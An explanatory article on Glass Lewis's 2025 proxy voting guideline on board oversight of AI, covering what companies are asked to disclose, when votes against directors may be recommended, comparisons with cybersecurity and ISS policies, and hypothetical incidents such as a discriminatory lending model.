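# Glass Lewis's 2025 voting guideline on board oversight of artificial intelligence

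## Proxy advisers, director elections and the 2025 guidelines

Glass Lewis, a San Francisco firm founded in 2003, is a proxy adviser, which means it researches shareholder meetings and recommends to investors how to vote at them. It bases one recommendation for each item on a company's ballot on its standard voting guidelines, called the benchmark policy. In November 2024 Glass Lewis added a section headed "Board Oversight of Artificial Intelligence" to the US edition. It asks companies that develop or use AI to disclose how their boards oversee it, and it may recommend votes against directors where poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. The section has applied to US meetings since 1 January 2025, but it may not last long in its present form because Glass Lewis intends to discontinue the benchmark policy after the 2027 meeting season.

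### Why investors buy voting advice

The board of directors of a US public company hires the chief executive and oversees management on behalf of the shareholders, who elect the directors at the annual meeting. Before the meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the board and the items up for a vote. Most shareholders then vote by proxy, without attending. Nearly all elections are uncontested, meaning there are exactly as many candidates as seats, so a shareholder who dislikes a nominee can refuse to support them but can't vote for someone else.

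This is manageable for someone with shares in five companies, but a large pension fund or asset manager may hold shares in thousands. It also has a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money it manages) to vote those shares in an informed way. The meetings are concentrated in the first half of the year. *How Plurality Voting Allows Directors to Stay on the Board Without Majority* (Rourke, Wenger and Wendt, 2026), by three Glass Lewis analysts, counts 22,635 US director elections in the firm's coverage between 1 January and 30 June 2025. Ballots usually also include items on executive pay and the choice of auditor.

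Proxy advisers research companies for investors and recommend how to vote. In *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis*, its compliance statement for 2025, Glass Lewis reports that it covered 22,648 companies and wrote 31,447 reports that year, 7,389 of them in North America, with a staff of about 558. Glass Lewis (2024) reported serving more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds. These clients pay for the research and recommendations, and for Viewpoint, an online platform for managing and recording their votes.

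Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), Glass Lewis's larger rival, also sells research, recommendations and voting services, and has its own benchmark policy. ISS recommendations affect voting outcomes more than Glass Lewis's do at most companies, according to *Glass Lewis 2025 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, a client alert from the law firm Cooley.

An adviser that also sells consulting to the companies it judges has a conflict of interest. Glass Lewis had a small business of this kind, which advised on share-based pay plans, and closed it in 2025.

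### From guideline to vote

Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* for the United States set an attendance threshold of 75% of a director's board and committee meetings combined. Glass Lewis typically recommends voting against a director who falls below it, such as one who attended eight of twelve meetings (67%). It makes exceptions for directors who have served less than a full year, and for absences that the company attributes in its proxy statement to serious illness or other extenuating circumstances.

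A Glass Lewis analyst finds the figure in the company's filings. The firm uses only public information, so a company with a valid reason has to disclose it publicly. The analyst checks whether an exception applies and, if none does, drafts a recommendation against the director, which senior staff review. Glass Lewis then publishes the recommendation in a Proxy Paper, its research report on the meeting, typically at least two to three weeks before the vote. All investor clients receive the same Proxy Paper at the same time, except some clients of its French and German subsidiaries. If the company disagrees, it can send those clients its reply through a service called the Report Feedback Statement.

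The recommendation to oppose the director's election is only advice, and clients handle it differently. One client has adopted the benchmark policy, so Viewpoint displays a recommendation to vote against the director. Another has a custom policy that sets minimum attendance at 60%. Analysts enter the attendance figure, the software applies that threshold, and Viewpoint displays a recommendation to vote for the director. A third client has asked to decide every attendance case itself. All three can override whatever Viewpoint displays.

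Glass Lewis has no authority to decide a client's vote, and it reports that a "supermajority" of its institutional clients use a custom policy or process. Cooley describes a more mixed population, in which some institutions always follow ISS or Glass Lewis, some treat the advice as one factor, and others follow their own policies. The two accounts are compatible because a "custom" policy can still rely on the benchmark. Many clients follow the benchmark recommendation on some items and their own rules on others.

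### What a vote against a director does

Suppose the director with poor attendance is already on the board, eight nominees are standing for its eight seats, and shareholders cast 40 million votes for her and 60 million in opposition.

Under plurality voting, the nominees with the most votes in favour fill the available seats. If there are eight nominees for eight seats, a single vote in favour is enough to elect each of them. Shareholders who oppose a nominee generally cannot vote against her. They can only "withhold" their votes, which has no more legal effect than abstaining.

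Under majority voting, the 60 million count as votes against her and outnumber the 40 million in favor, so she fails to win election. She may still keep her seat, because most companies with majority voting rely on a resignation policy, under which the failed nominee submits a resignation and the board decides whether to accept it. She has to leave only under what Glass Lewis calls "true majority" voting, after a transition period that typically lasts up to 90 days. The table applies the comparison of voting standards in Glass Lewis' *Market Overview* to her case.

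| Voting standard | How shareholders oppose her | Result with 40 million for, 60 million opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Withhold | She wins and stays |
| Plurality with a resignation policy | Withhold | She wins but must offer to resign; the board may refuse |
| Majority with a resignation policy | Vote against | She loses and must offer to resign; the board may refuse |
| True majority | Vote against | She loses and must leave |

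Plurality voting is the default under Delaware corporate law, and many smaller companies have kept it. Rourke and colleagues found that 1,882 companies in Glass Lewis's US coverage use it in uncontested elections. Only 22 of them are in the S&P 500, the index of the largest US companies. Most S&P 500 companies have adopted majority voting.

Few directors fail to win majority support, and most of those who do stay on the board. Of the 22,635 director elections in the 2025 season, 72 ended without majority support for the nominee. Seven of those directors resigned, boards rejected the resignations of six more, and the companies did nothing in the other 59 cases. Fifty of the 72 sat on boards with plurality voting and no resignation policy, so no one was required to act. By Rourke and colleagues' own count, 27 directors left and boards rejected 28 resignations over the 2023, 2024 and 2025 seasons,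 which contradicts their statement that boards reject the vast majority of resignations. The bigger obstacle to departures seems to be that most of these directors never have to offer to resign.

Opposition to a director can matter even when it falls well short of 50%. About 84% of nominees in the 2025 season received more than 91% support, so a director with 70% stands out. Glass Lewis calls on boards to respond once opposition passes 20%. If a director stays on after a majority opposes them, and the company does not fix the underlying problem, Glass Lewis may recommend voting the following year against the chair of the nominating committee, the group of directors that picks candidates.

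The benchmark policy is private advice to investors and has no legal force, so any pressure on a company to follow it comes from shareholders. In the disclaimer to its overview of voting standards, Glass Lewis states that no regulator, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has set or approved the contents. It adds that best practice often exceeds the legal minimum.

### The yearly revision and the 2024 survey

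Glass Lewis revises its guidelines every year. For the United States and other markets where shareholder meetings fall mainly in the first half of the year, it publishes the new edition in November or December and applies it from January. According to *Proxy voting Policies*, its web page for companies, the firm draws on client calls and roundtables, discussions with companies, shareholder votes from the previous season, and its researchers' review of regulatory changes, market trends and industry guidelines. Since 2023 it has also run a policy survey, mainly on questions where its other conversations have not produced a clear consensus.

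Glass Lewis' *Policy Survey 2024* drew 487 responses, 113 from investors and 374 from others, including 313 companies. Under the heading "AI Governance and Ethics", Glass Lewis asked what respondents expected of boards on AI and how important they found various parts of a company's disclosure about AI risk. It also used AI as an example in a question about voting against nominating committees when no director has expertise in a relevant area.

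Most non-investors thought it was too early to hold any company's board accountable for AI issues, but more than three quarters of investors disagreed. Glass Lewis (2024) put the investor figure first when it announced the results on 11 November 2024. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because only 89 investors answered that set of questions and many respondents of every type wanted an option that the form did not offer, for companies where AI is a material issue. One US investor commented that it was too early to penalise companies outside the AI sector, but that those at the forefront should be paying close attention to the risks.

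The two groups agreed more on other points. A majority of each rated disclosure about data security and privacy weaknesses in AI as very important. Most investors did not expect every board to have an AI specialist, and several respondents in both groups preferred that the whole board learn about the subject.

### The release of 14 November 2024

Three days after the survey results, Glass Lewis released its 2025 guidelines for the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. The law firm Cooley called the US changes relatively minor but considered the AI section notable because Glass Lewis had no previous policy on AI. *Glass Lewis Releases 2025 Benchmark Policy Updates*, a summary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, describes the US changes as "less numerous than in recent years".

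Glass Lewis added the AI section and revised two other passages. It now asks boards to engage with shareholders when a shareholder proposal (a resolution that a shareholder puts on the ballot, usually advisory in the US) wins significant support, generally more than 30%, but not a majority. The other revision concerns what happens to executives' unvested share awards when control of the company changes hands. The remaining changes mostly clarified existing positions on executive pay and on companies that move their legal home to another state or country.

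ISS proposed nothing comparable on AI at the time. It opened a consultation on its 2025 policies four days later. The US items listed in *Proxy Advisors Publish US Voting Policies And Guidelines* (Carey, 2024) concern takeover defences, shell companies formed to buy other businesses, environmental proposals and executive pay.

Glass Lewis' separate *2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2024) on shareholder proposals and ESG (environmental, social and governance) issues apply globally and include a new policy on proposals about companies' use of AI. Ervine (2024) quotes the main passage in *Glass Lewis Issues ’25 Voting Guidelines*. Glass Lewis decides case by case, considering what the proposal requests, what the company and its peers already disclose about AI, and any lawsuits, fines or high-profile controversies over the company's use of the technology. This policy applies more readily than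 the AI section because Glass Lewis generally has to take a position on a proposal that reaches a ballot, whether or not anything has gone wrong at the company.

The AI section also appears in guidelines outside the United States. Glass Lewis's press release mentioned it only under the US heading, but the guidelines for the United Kingdom and Continental Europe carry the same wording from January 2025, according to Georgeson's *Glass Lewis 2025 policy updates*, a memo on the European editions. The 2024 policies there did not mention AI. Glass Lewis released the Canadian edition in late November 2024, also for meetings from 1 January 2025, according to Sodali & Co's *Glass Lewis Benchmark Policy Changes for 2025* (2024).

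The Canadian edition of Glass Lewis' *2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* also has a new AI section, and the summary of it is slightly broader on one point. After material harm, Glass Lewis may recommend votes against "other matters up for a shareholder vote" as well as against the directors it holds accountable, which could be useful in a year when the responsible director is not standing for election. The 2026 US edition keeps the AI section, which follows the cybersecurity guideline under a shared heading, "Board Oversight of Technology".

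## What companies are asked to disclose about AI oversight

The main request in the AI section of the 2026 edition is that every company that develops AI, or uses it in its operations, disclose its board's role in overseeing AI and how it keeps its directors well informed about the subject. Glass Lewis sets no minimum company size or level of AI use, so the request covers both a chipmaker and a retailer whose only AI is a customer service chatbot. Glass Lewis doesn't say where to disclose this, but the proxy statement is the obvious place because it already describes the board.

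### The wording, clause by clause

Alongside this request, Glass Lewis gives looser advice on managing AI. It says boards "should" be aware of any material risks from the company's development or use of AI and take steps to reduce them. A risk is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. At a bank, a lending model that discriminates against some borrowers could qualify, while a chatbot that helps staff write emails probably would not. Glass Lewis does not ask companies to publish a list of their AI risks.

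Glass Lewis says companies "should consider" adopting "strong internal frameworks that include ethical considerations", but does not define a framework. It could be a written policy that lists the permitted uses of AI, names the person who approves new uses, and explains how staff test for errors and bias. On a literal reading, a company that considers adopting a framework and decides against it has done what Glass Lewis asks. The same sentence of the guideline mentions ensuring "a sufficient level of oversight", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether companies should ensure this or only consider it.

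The wording on expertise is weaker still. Glass Lewis says boards "may seek to" fill gaps in their skills through continued education, the appointment of directors who know about AI, or both. But it mainly asks companies to disclose how they are "ensuring directors are fully versed" in AI, and a board that has done neither would have nothing to report. The request therefore puts some pressure on boards to arrange training, even though Glass Lewis presents training as optional.

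Glass Lewis lets companies choose whether to assign AI oversight to the full board, particular directors, a separate committee, or an existing committee. It accepts the same four arrangements for environmental and social risks, but it wants companies to write those responsibilities into committee charters or other governing documents. It also generally recommends voting against the governance committee chair at a company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, that does not explicitly disclose the board's role in overseeing these risks. For AI, Glass Lewis does not ask for a charter provision, and poor disclosure generally does not affect its director recommendations unless a material incident has occurred.

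The request did not change between 2025 and 2026. Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*, a law firm's summary, quotes the 2025 sentence on the board's role, and the 2026 edition uses the same words. The advice on risks and frameworks probably carried over too, because AI is not among the main 2026 changes that Glass Lewis lists or the key updates in Wilson Sonsini's *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*.

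The wording did change in the 2026 edition. In 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer, Glass Lewis wrote that it believed board-level oversight of AI was important. In 2026, it wrote instead that "market best practice indicates" this. Glass Lewis made similar changes throughout the document to present the guidelines as one of several policies it offers to clients with different opinions.

### A vague disclosure and a better one

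Suppose an insurer uses AI to price policies and screen claims, and its proxy statement contains this sentence:

> The Board recognizes the transformative potential of artificial intelligence and oversees the related risks and opportunities as part of its regular review of strategy.

A shareholder learns from this that the board is responsible for AI, which was true anyway because the board is responsible for everything. The insurer could instead write:

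> The Risk Committee oversees our use of AI under its charter, and the full Board reviews our AI strategy once a year. The chief risk officer reports to the Committee each quarter on the models that price policies and screen claims. Our main concerns are unfair discrimination and wrongful denials. We test the models for both, and our AI policy requires an employee to review every denial. All nine directors completed two training sessions on AI this year, and one of them previously managed a machine learning team.

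The table compares the two versions with the 2026 wording.

| Subject | Strength of the wording | Vague version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing material AI risks | Should | Names no risk and no action | Names two risks, with tests and human review |
| Internal framework with ethical considerations | Should consider | Nothing | AI policy and tests for discrimination |
| Director education or AI expertise | May | Nothing | Training for all, one director with experience |
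| Disclosing the board's role | Should | The board "oversees" | Committee, charter, quarterly reports, annual review |
| Disclosing how directors stay informed | Should | Nothing | Two training sessions this year |
| Choice of structure | Up to the company | Full board, apparently | Risk committee and full board |

In the fuller version, the sentences on the committee and the training would be enough to answer the AI section's disclosure request, and the insurer could leave out the claims models. But in its separate 2025 guidelines on shareholder proposals, Glass Lewis also encourages companies to disclose enough for shareholders to broadly understand how the companies use AI and whether they have taken ethics into account. The sentences on the models and the AI policy help provide that information.

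### How many companies comply

In *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a study Glass Lewis released in March 2026, Wenger reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies. She found that 54% disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Of those, 63% gave the job to a specific committee, most often audit or technology, and 37% kept it with the full board. She also found that 45% had an AI policy or a clear description of the principles that govern their use of AI.

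In the first year that the AI section applied, only 28% of the largest companies in the country both disclosed oversight of AI and had an AI policy. Another 26% disclosed oversight without a policy, 17% had a policy without disclosing oversight, and 29% gave shareholders neither kind of information.

Wenger compares these figures with US investors' answers to Glass Lewis's surveys. In 2024, 65% wanted all companies to disclose clearly how the board oversees AI, 46% chose the full board or a committee as the right place for oversight, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a charter or similar document. The AI section follows this pattern quite closely, since Glass Lewis asks for disclosure but leaves the structure open and doesn't insist on a charter. In the 2025 survey, 67% of US investors evaluated AI issues case by case and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on them. These percentages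 come from a small group of respondents, so differences of a few points mean little.

Wenger also examined three companies in more detail, checking for board oversight, directors' AI skills, director education, an AI policy, discussion of AI risks, and AI-related shareholder proposals on the ballot.

- Meta assigned AI to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee. It described AI risks and copyright lawsuits in its annual report, but its proxy statement gave no information on directors' skills or continuing education. Its 2025 ballot carried several AI proposals.
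- Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews trends in AI and management's policies on generative AI. The bank identified no director with AI-specific expertise, but it did report a training programme that covers AI. Its annual report discusses AI-assisted fraud, including identity theft.
- Lockheed Martin kept primary oversight with the full board and divided particular subjects among three committees. One of them regularly assesses AI in the company's classified programmes. Lockheed was the only one of the three to identify directors with AI expertise, and it had no AI proposals on its ballot.

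Wenger suggests that Lockheed's good disclosure and contact with investors may have prevented shareholder proposals. That is possible, but three hand-picked companies can't establish it. Meta runs very large public social networks and Lockheed sells weapons, so campaigners might well treat them differently whatever their proxy statements contain.

ISS reached a much lower figure from a much larger group of companies in its report *Mind the Governance Gap*, which Morrison (2026) summarises in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*. ISS reviewed the proxy disclosures of more than 3,000 US companies and found that 245 of them, or at most about 8%, disclosed some level of board oversight of AI. Disclosures about AI governance, including directors' AI expertise, came mainly from information technology and a few other sectors that rely heavily on digital technology or automation.

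The gap between 54% and 8% is mostly about size, I would guess from simple arithmetic.

Even if the 245 included all 54 of Wenger's companies, the other 191 would be less than 7% of the remaining 2,900 or more companies. The largest companies have more lawyers, more investors asking questions and often more AI.

Different definitions of oversight could explain some of the rest. Citigroup's committee "reviews trends" that include AI. One researcher might count that as oversight, while another might require that the committee be explicitly assigned AI risk. Researchers would disagree in the same way about the imaginary insurer's vague sentence.

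Neither count can show that Glass Lewis caused any of the disclosure. Wenger's figures cover a single year, and there is no comparable figure from before the AI section existed. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the request applies to every US company that uses AI. Companies had other reasons to write about the subject, including their own growing use of AI, lawsuits and questions from investors. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the SEC recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, which will make later increases harder to attribute to Glass Lewis. A better test would follow the same companies from 2024 onwards and check whether disclosure grew faster at those whose shareholders tend to follow Glass Lewis.

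### Shareholder proposals on AI

Weak disclosure can affect how Glass Lewis judges a shareholder proposal about AI, even if the company has had no AI incident. Glass Lewis reviews these proposals case by case. It considers the disclosures of the company and its peers, lawsuits and controversies, how the company oversees AI, and any other sign that its handling of AI poses a clear risk to shareholder value. It gives no weights for these factors and no minimum score.

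In a hypothetical case, a shareholder proposal asks the insurer for an annual report on how it uses AI in claims decisions. The insurer has published only its vague sentence, while its main competitors publish detailed AI policies. No one has sued it and no regulator has fined it. Glass Lewis could still recommend voting for the proposal, because it generally supports proposals clearly linked to shareholder value or risk when the company has not dealt with the issue adequately. The insurer would have a better case for a recommendation against the proposal if it had published the fuller version.

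A proposal that told the insurer to stop using AI in claims would probably do worse, because Glass Lewis generally leaves day-to-day decisions to management and opposes shareholder proposals that try to micromanage a company.

Few companies face a shareholder proposal about AI. Cave, O'Brien and Hearon (2024), in *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, described a rise in such proposals in the United States as investors became more worried about the effects of AI on people and the planet. The number then seems to have levelled off. Wenger counted nine proposals explicitly about companies' use of AI in 2024, out of 36 on technology, and nine out of 29 in 2025. The total depends on what counts as an AI proposal. Mishra (2025), in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, treats the very large data centres associated with AI as part of the subject.

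Vote totals can also understate support among shareholders unaffiliated with the company. At Meta's 2025 meeting, shareholders voted on proposals requesting reports on subjects including the oversight of AI data use and the risk of deepfakes in online child exploitation. Wenger reports that several of the AI proposals won high support from unaffiliated shareholders, but that this support was masked by Meta's dual-class share structure, which gives some shares more votes than others. For example, if insiders control 60% of a company's votes and oppose a proposal, support from half of the other votes gives an official result of 20%.

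### The future of Rule 14a-8

These proposals reach the ballot through Rule 14a-8, the SEC rule that determines when a US company must include a shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials. The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026, but the SEC had proposed to abolish it.

A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" response, an assurance that they would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded it. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in late 2025. On 14 August 2026 they stopped answering all of them until further notice, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC and the shareholder when they intend to exclude a proposal, but they now decide for themselves whether the exclusion is legal.

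This did not lead to mass exclusions. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites Reuters figures that companies had included 66% of known proposals by 15 June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. The percentages alone don't show why. Companies may have feared lawsuits, or shareholders may have chosen their proposals more carefully. IR Impact also notes that the old process gave new issues a chance to reach the ballot, which matters for a subject as new as AI.

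On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave the matter to state law and companies' governing documents. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's authority under the Securities Exchange Act and has held back the development of state law. A related amendment would let management use the proxies it collects to vote on proposals it has left off its proxy card, unless a shareholder opts out.

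In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, McRitchie (2026) writes that comments closed on 20 November and a final vote could come before the 2027 meeting season. McRitchie objects that boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a company could set its own terms for accepting proposals. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report that experts expect possible litigation, which could pause the rescission even after a final vote.

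If the rule is eliminated, Glass Lewis's policy on AI proposals will apply to fewer ballots, perhaps very few. The disclosure request in the AI section does not depend on the rule, because directors will still stand for election. But companies with poor disclosure would lose one of the few reasons to improve it before something goes wrong.

### Does the request produce anything useful?

Companies may respond to Glass Lewis's request for disclosure with boilerplate. A lawyer can write a vague sentence in a minute and reuse it every year, and Glass Lewis generally won't recommend voting against directors because of it. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because naming a committee identifies the directors whom shareholders might later blame. Some advisers don't pass the request on to companies. Fenwick's *Glass Lewis Releases 2025 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2024), a law firm's summary,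 covers the conditions for recommendations against directors but omits the request for disclosure.

The request that directors be "fully versed" in AI is especially easy to satisfy on paper, because a proxy statement can describe both an hour-long webinar and a term of serious study as "director education". The SEC's advisory committee recommended that companies also define "artificial intelligence". That would help a little, because a promise to oversee AI means less when readers can't tell which systems it covers.

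Still, some of the information is useful even in a standard format. Shareholders can check the name of the responsible committee against its charter and ask its members about AI at the next meeting with investors. Citigroup's and Lockheed's disclosures also show that companies can be specific without revealing anything sensitive, as Lockheed did even for classified work. The request is therefore easiest to justify for information about who is responsible and how often they receive reports. It is much harder to justify as a way to learn whether the directors understand what they hear, because a proxy statement is unlikely to reveal that.

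## When Glass Lewis may recommend votes against directors

Glass Lewis does not usually recommend votes against directors because their company discloses too little about AI. It may do so after an AI-related incident with material consequences, but only if it finds fault with the board.

### The rule step by step

Glass Lewis's own summary of the 2025 rule, which *Glass Lewis Issues ’25 Voting Guidelines* quotes, works like this:

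1. If there has been no material incident, Glass Lewis generally makes no voting recommendation on the basis of AI oversight or disclosure.
2. If there is evidence that insufficient oversight or management of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, Glass Lewis reviews the company's overall governance and identifies the directors or committees responsible for AI risks.
3. It examines how the board responded to the problem and what the company disclosed about it.
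4. If it finds the board's oversight, response or disclosure insufficient, it may recommend votes against "appropriate directors".

"Generally" allows exceptions, though the summary gives no examples. "May" means that Glass Lewis can find a board at fault and still support every nominee. Summaries of the rule can omit these qualifications. For example, according to Winston & Strawn's *Glass Lewis 2025 U.S. Proxy Voting Policies* (2024), Glass Lewis "will not" base recommendations solely on AI governance unless a major incident has occurred, which is a firmer commitment than Glass Lewis made.

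The words "or management" in step 2 matter because they include harm that wasn't caused by poor board oversight. If poor board oversight caused the harm, the board has already failed one of the tests in step 4. But if executives ignored a sound policy and hid this from the directors, management is at fault, and Glass Lewis can still conclude that the board did its job.

Steps 1 and 2 also leave a gap. A serious AI failure might injure members of the public but cost shareholders almost nothing. If that failure counts as a material incident, the general restraint in step 1 no longer applies, but the review in step 2 does not apply either, because it requires harm to shareholders. Glass Lewis does not explain what it would do in that case.

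The guideline doesn't define "appropriate directors" either. Wilson Sonsini takes the phrase to mean the nominees responsible for overseeing AI risks, which fits step 2. This reading is easy to apply if the company has assigned AI oversight to a committee. If it hasn't, Glass Lewis could hold the whole board, the chair or nobody responsible.

### What Glass Lewis copied from its cybersecurity rule

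Most of this is modeled on a cyberattack rule that Glass Lewis introduced for 2023. *Glass Lewis 2023 Policies Guidelines*, a memo by Castro, Keatinge and Vu (2022), describes the rule. Glass Lewis encouraged every company to disclose the board's role in cybersecurity and how the company kept directors "fully versed" in the subject. It generally did not base voting recommendations on a company's cybersecurity oversight or disclosure. But if a cyberattack caused significant harm to shareholders, Glass Lewis looked closely at the company's disclosure and could recommend votes against appropriate directors if it found the disclosure or oversight insufficient.

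Glass Lewis expanded the rule a year later, after the SEC required public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within days and to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Keatinge (2023), in *2024 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, cites those requirements as the background to the change. In the 2024 edition, Glass Lewis added the board's response to an attack as a possible reason to oppose directors. It also wrote that shareholders of a company materially affected by an attack can "reasonably expect periodic updates" on the progress of the recovery.

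As quoted in the National Law Review, Glass Lewis wanted these updates to include when the company fully restored its systems, when it returned to normal operations, and what help it is giving the people affected. The updates should continue until the company considers the damage fully repaired, but should leave out technical details that could help attackers.

The AI section copies the request for disclosure, the general restraint in voting recommendations before an incident, and the three tests of oversight, response and disclosure. Its method of finding the responsible directors comes instead from Glass Lewis's 2023 guideline on environmental and social issues. There, Glass Lewis said in nearly the same words that it would review a company's overall governance practices and identify which directors or committees were in charge.

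The AI guideline does not ask companies for periodic updates or list what they should disclose after an AI failure. But Glass Lewis does consider disclosure when deciding whether to recommend votes against directors, so a company that stays silent takes a risk. The company could usefully report when it withdrew the system, how many customers the errors affected and whether it has compensated them.

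The AI guideline also lacks a matching SEC reporting requirement. After a serious cyberattack, a company must decide whether the incident is material and, if so, disclose it in a public filing. The filing gives an analyst a date, a description and the company's admission that the incident was important, though it doesn't settle whether shareholders suffered enough harm for Glass Lewis to act. For an AI failure that is not also a cyberattack, the analyst may have to start from a lawsuit, a regulator's order or a newspaper report.

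The AI rule is also narrower in what prompts Glass Lewis to examine the board. A material impact from an attack is enough under the 2024 cybersecurity rule, but under the AI rule there must already be evidence that poor oversight or management caused the harm. Glass Lewis also considers cyber risk material for all companies, but it asks boards to deal with "any" material risks from AI, which allows that some companies have none.

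### Environmental and social oversight

Glass Lewis is stricter about environmental and social issues than about AI. Since January 2023, according to Castro and colleagues, it has opposed governance committee chairs at Russell 1000 companies over missing disclosure on these issues, even when nothing has gone wrong.

| | Cybersecurity | AI | Environmental and social oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can missing disclosure alone count against a director? | Generally no | Generally no | Generally yes, at Russell 1000 companies |
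| What prompts a closer look at the board? | An attack with a material impact | Evidence that poor oversight or management caused material harm | No explicit disclosure of the board's role |
| Who may face opposition? | "Appropriate directors" | "Appropriate directors" | Governance committee chair |
| Does Glass Lewis ask for updates during recovery? | Yes | No | Not relevant |

By Wenger's definition, 46 companies in the S&P 100 disclosed no board oversight of AI in 2025, the first year Glass Lewis had a guideline on the subject. If Glass Lewis had applied its environmental and social approach to AI, it would generally have recommended votes against those companies' governance chairs if they were up for election, even at companies that had had no AI failures.

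A separate rule on environmental and social risks, as worded in the 2023 edition, lets Glass Lewis recommend votes against the responsible directors when mismanagement of those risks has damaged shareholder value or "threatened" it. If the board has not explicitly assigned oversight, Glass Lewis may oppose members of the audit committee instead. The AI rule requires actual harm and names no substitute committee. Under the rule as written, a company can therefore make it harder for Glass Lewis to single out a director by never putting anyone in charge of AI, although an analyst might reasonably hold that against the whole board.

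### How ISS treats failures of AI oversight

ISS had no separate voting rule for AI oversight as of August 2026, judging by *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), the law firm Weil's chart of the grounds on which ISS opposes directors. It relies on a general rule about governance failures, which allows it under "extraordinary circumstances" to recommend votes against individual directors, a committee or the entire board for a material failure of risk oversight. ISS's examples of such failures include bribery, large or repeated fines from regulators, and significant legal judgments or settlements.

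An AI failure could easily lead to a fine or settlement of that kind, so ISS can respond without a rule specific to AI. Its examples also give companies a better idea of what counts as serious than Glass Lewis's word "material" does. But "extraordinary circumstances" sounds like a stricter standard than Glass Lewis's, and ISS does not single out a company's disclosures after an AI incident as a reason to oppose directors.

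In October 2025, ISS added questions about AI oversight to its Governance QualityScore, a rating of companies that it sells to investors. The questions, listed in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore* (2025), include whether the board oversees AI and how many directors have AI skills. A poor answer can affect a company's rating, but the rating is not a voting recommendation.

A stricter ISS policy would divide its respondents. In its 2025 survey, which Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* summarises, ISS asked whether companies should use a global framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Among investors, 58% thought it was timely for companies engaging with AI to do so, while 84% of the other respondents thought it was too early to rely on such frameworks.

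### A lender with a discriminatory model

Suppose a listed lender makes an annual profit of $400 million and has 100 million shares worth $50 each, for a market value of $5 billion. In January 2025 it starts using an AI model to decide loan applications. The model rejects people from certain neighbourhoods twice as often as people elsewhere with similar credit records. In October 2026 a regulator fines the lender $120 million and orders it to repay $40 million to customers. Its next annual meeting is in May 2027.

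The incident is material by any sensible definition, since its total cost of $160 million is 40% of annual profit, or $1.60 per share. A $2 million penalty, at 0.5% of profit, almost certainly would not be material. A $20 million penalty, at 5% of profit, is harder to classify. Accountants often use 5% as a rough starting point for materiality, but Glass Lewis has not adopted that figure or any other.

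The regulator's order states that the lender ran the model for 14 months before testing it for discrimination. The risk committee saw the test results in March 2026 and did nothing until August. These facts are strong evidence that poor oversight or management caused the harm. But Glass Lewis uses only public information, so it depends heavily on what the regulator publishes. If the lender had settled without a detailed order, an analyst might know the size of the fine but almost nothing about who had ignored what.

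Four of the board's nine directors sit on the risk committee, whose charter covers lending models. The chair and one other member have served since 2022, while the other two joined in September 2026, after the lender had withdrawn the model. Blaming the newcomers for the delay would be unfair, so the "appropriate directors" are probably the two longer-serving members.

The board's oversight was poor. If the lender says only that it "takes compliance seriously" in its proxy statement, Glass Lewis has a case that the board's oversight, response and disclosure were all insufficient. It would probably recommend votes against the chair and the other long-serving member, and for the remaining seven directors unless it had an unrelated objection to them.

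Now suppose the lender repaid every customer by January, hired an outside firm to test its models, cut the chief executive's bonus and explained all of this in the proxy statement. Glass Lewis could still oppose both directors, because insufficient oversight is enough by itself. It could also oppose only the chair, or nobody. Because the guideline uses the word "may", the lender could not confidently predict the outcome.

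Glass Lewis might not need the AI section in this case, because an older guideline on risk management covers significant losses and writedowns on financial assets. In the 2023 edition, Glass Lewis wrote that it "will" recommend votes against risk committee members whose poor oversight contributed to a sizable loss, which is firmer than "may". A fine may not count as that kind of loss, but the older guideline would fit well if the model had also approved $200 million of loans that borrowers never repaid. ISS could act too, since a large regulatory fine is one of its examples of failed risk oversight. The AI section therefore adds only a little to the existing reasons for opposing directors at banks. It probably matters more in other industries, where boards have had less reason to think of software as a major risk.

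### Alphabet and Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to stop using California's freeways in November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the state acted after several of the company's cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets. It says no collisions or injuries resulted.

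A car that drives into a freeway construction site could kill someone, but the harm to Alphabet's shareholders is much less obvious. If the pause costs Waymo $50 million, the loss would be roughly 0.014% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Glass Lewis would also need evidence that poor oversight or management caused material harm, and a mistake by the cars does not establish that by itself. On these facts, Glass Lewis seems unlikely to recommend votes against Alphabet's directors under the AI section.

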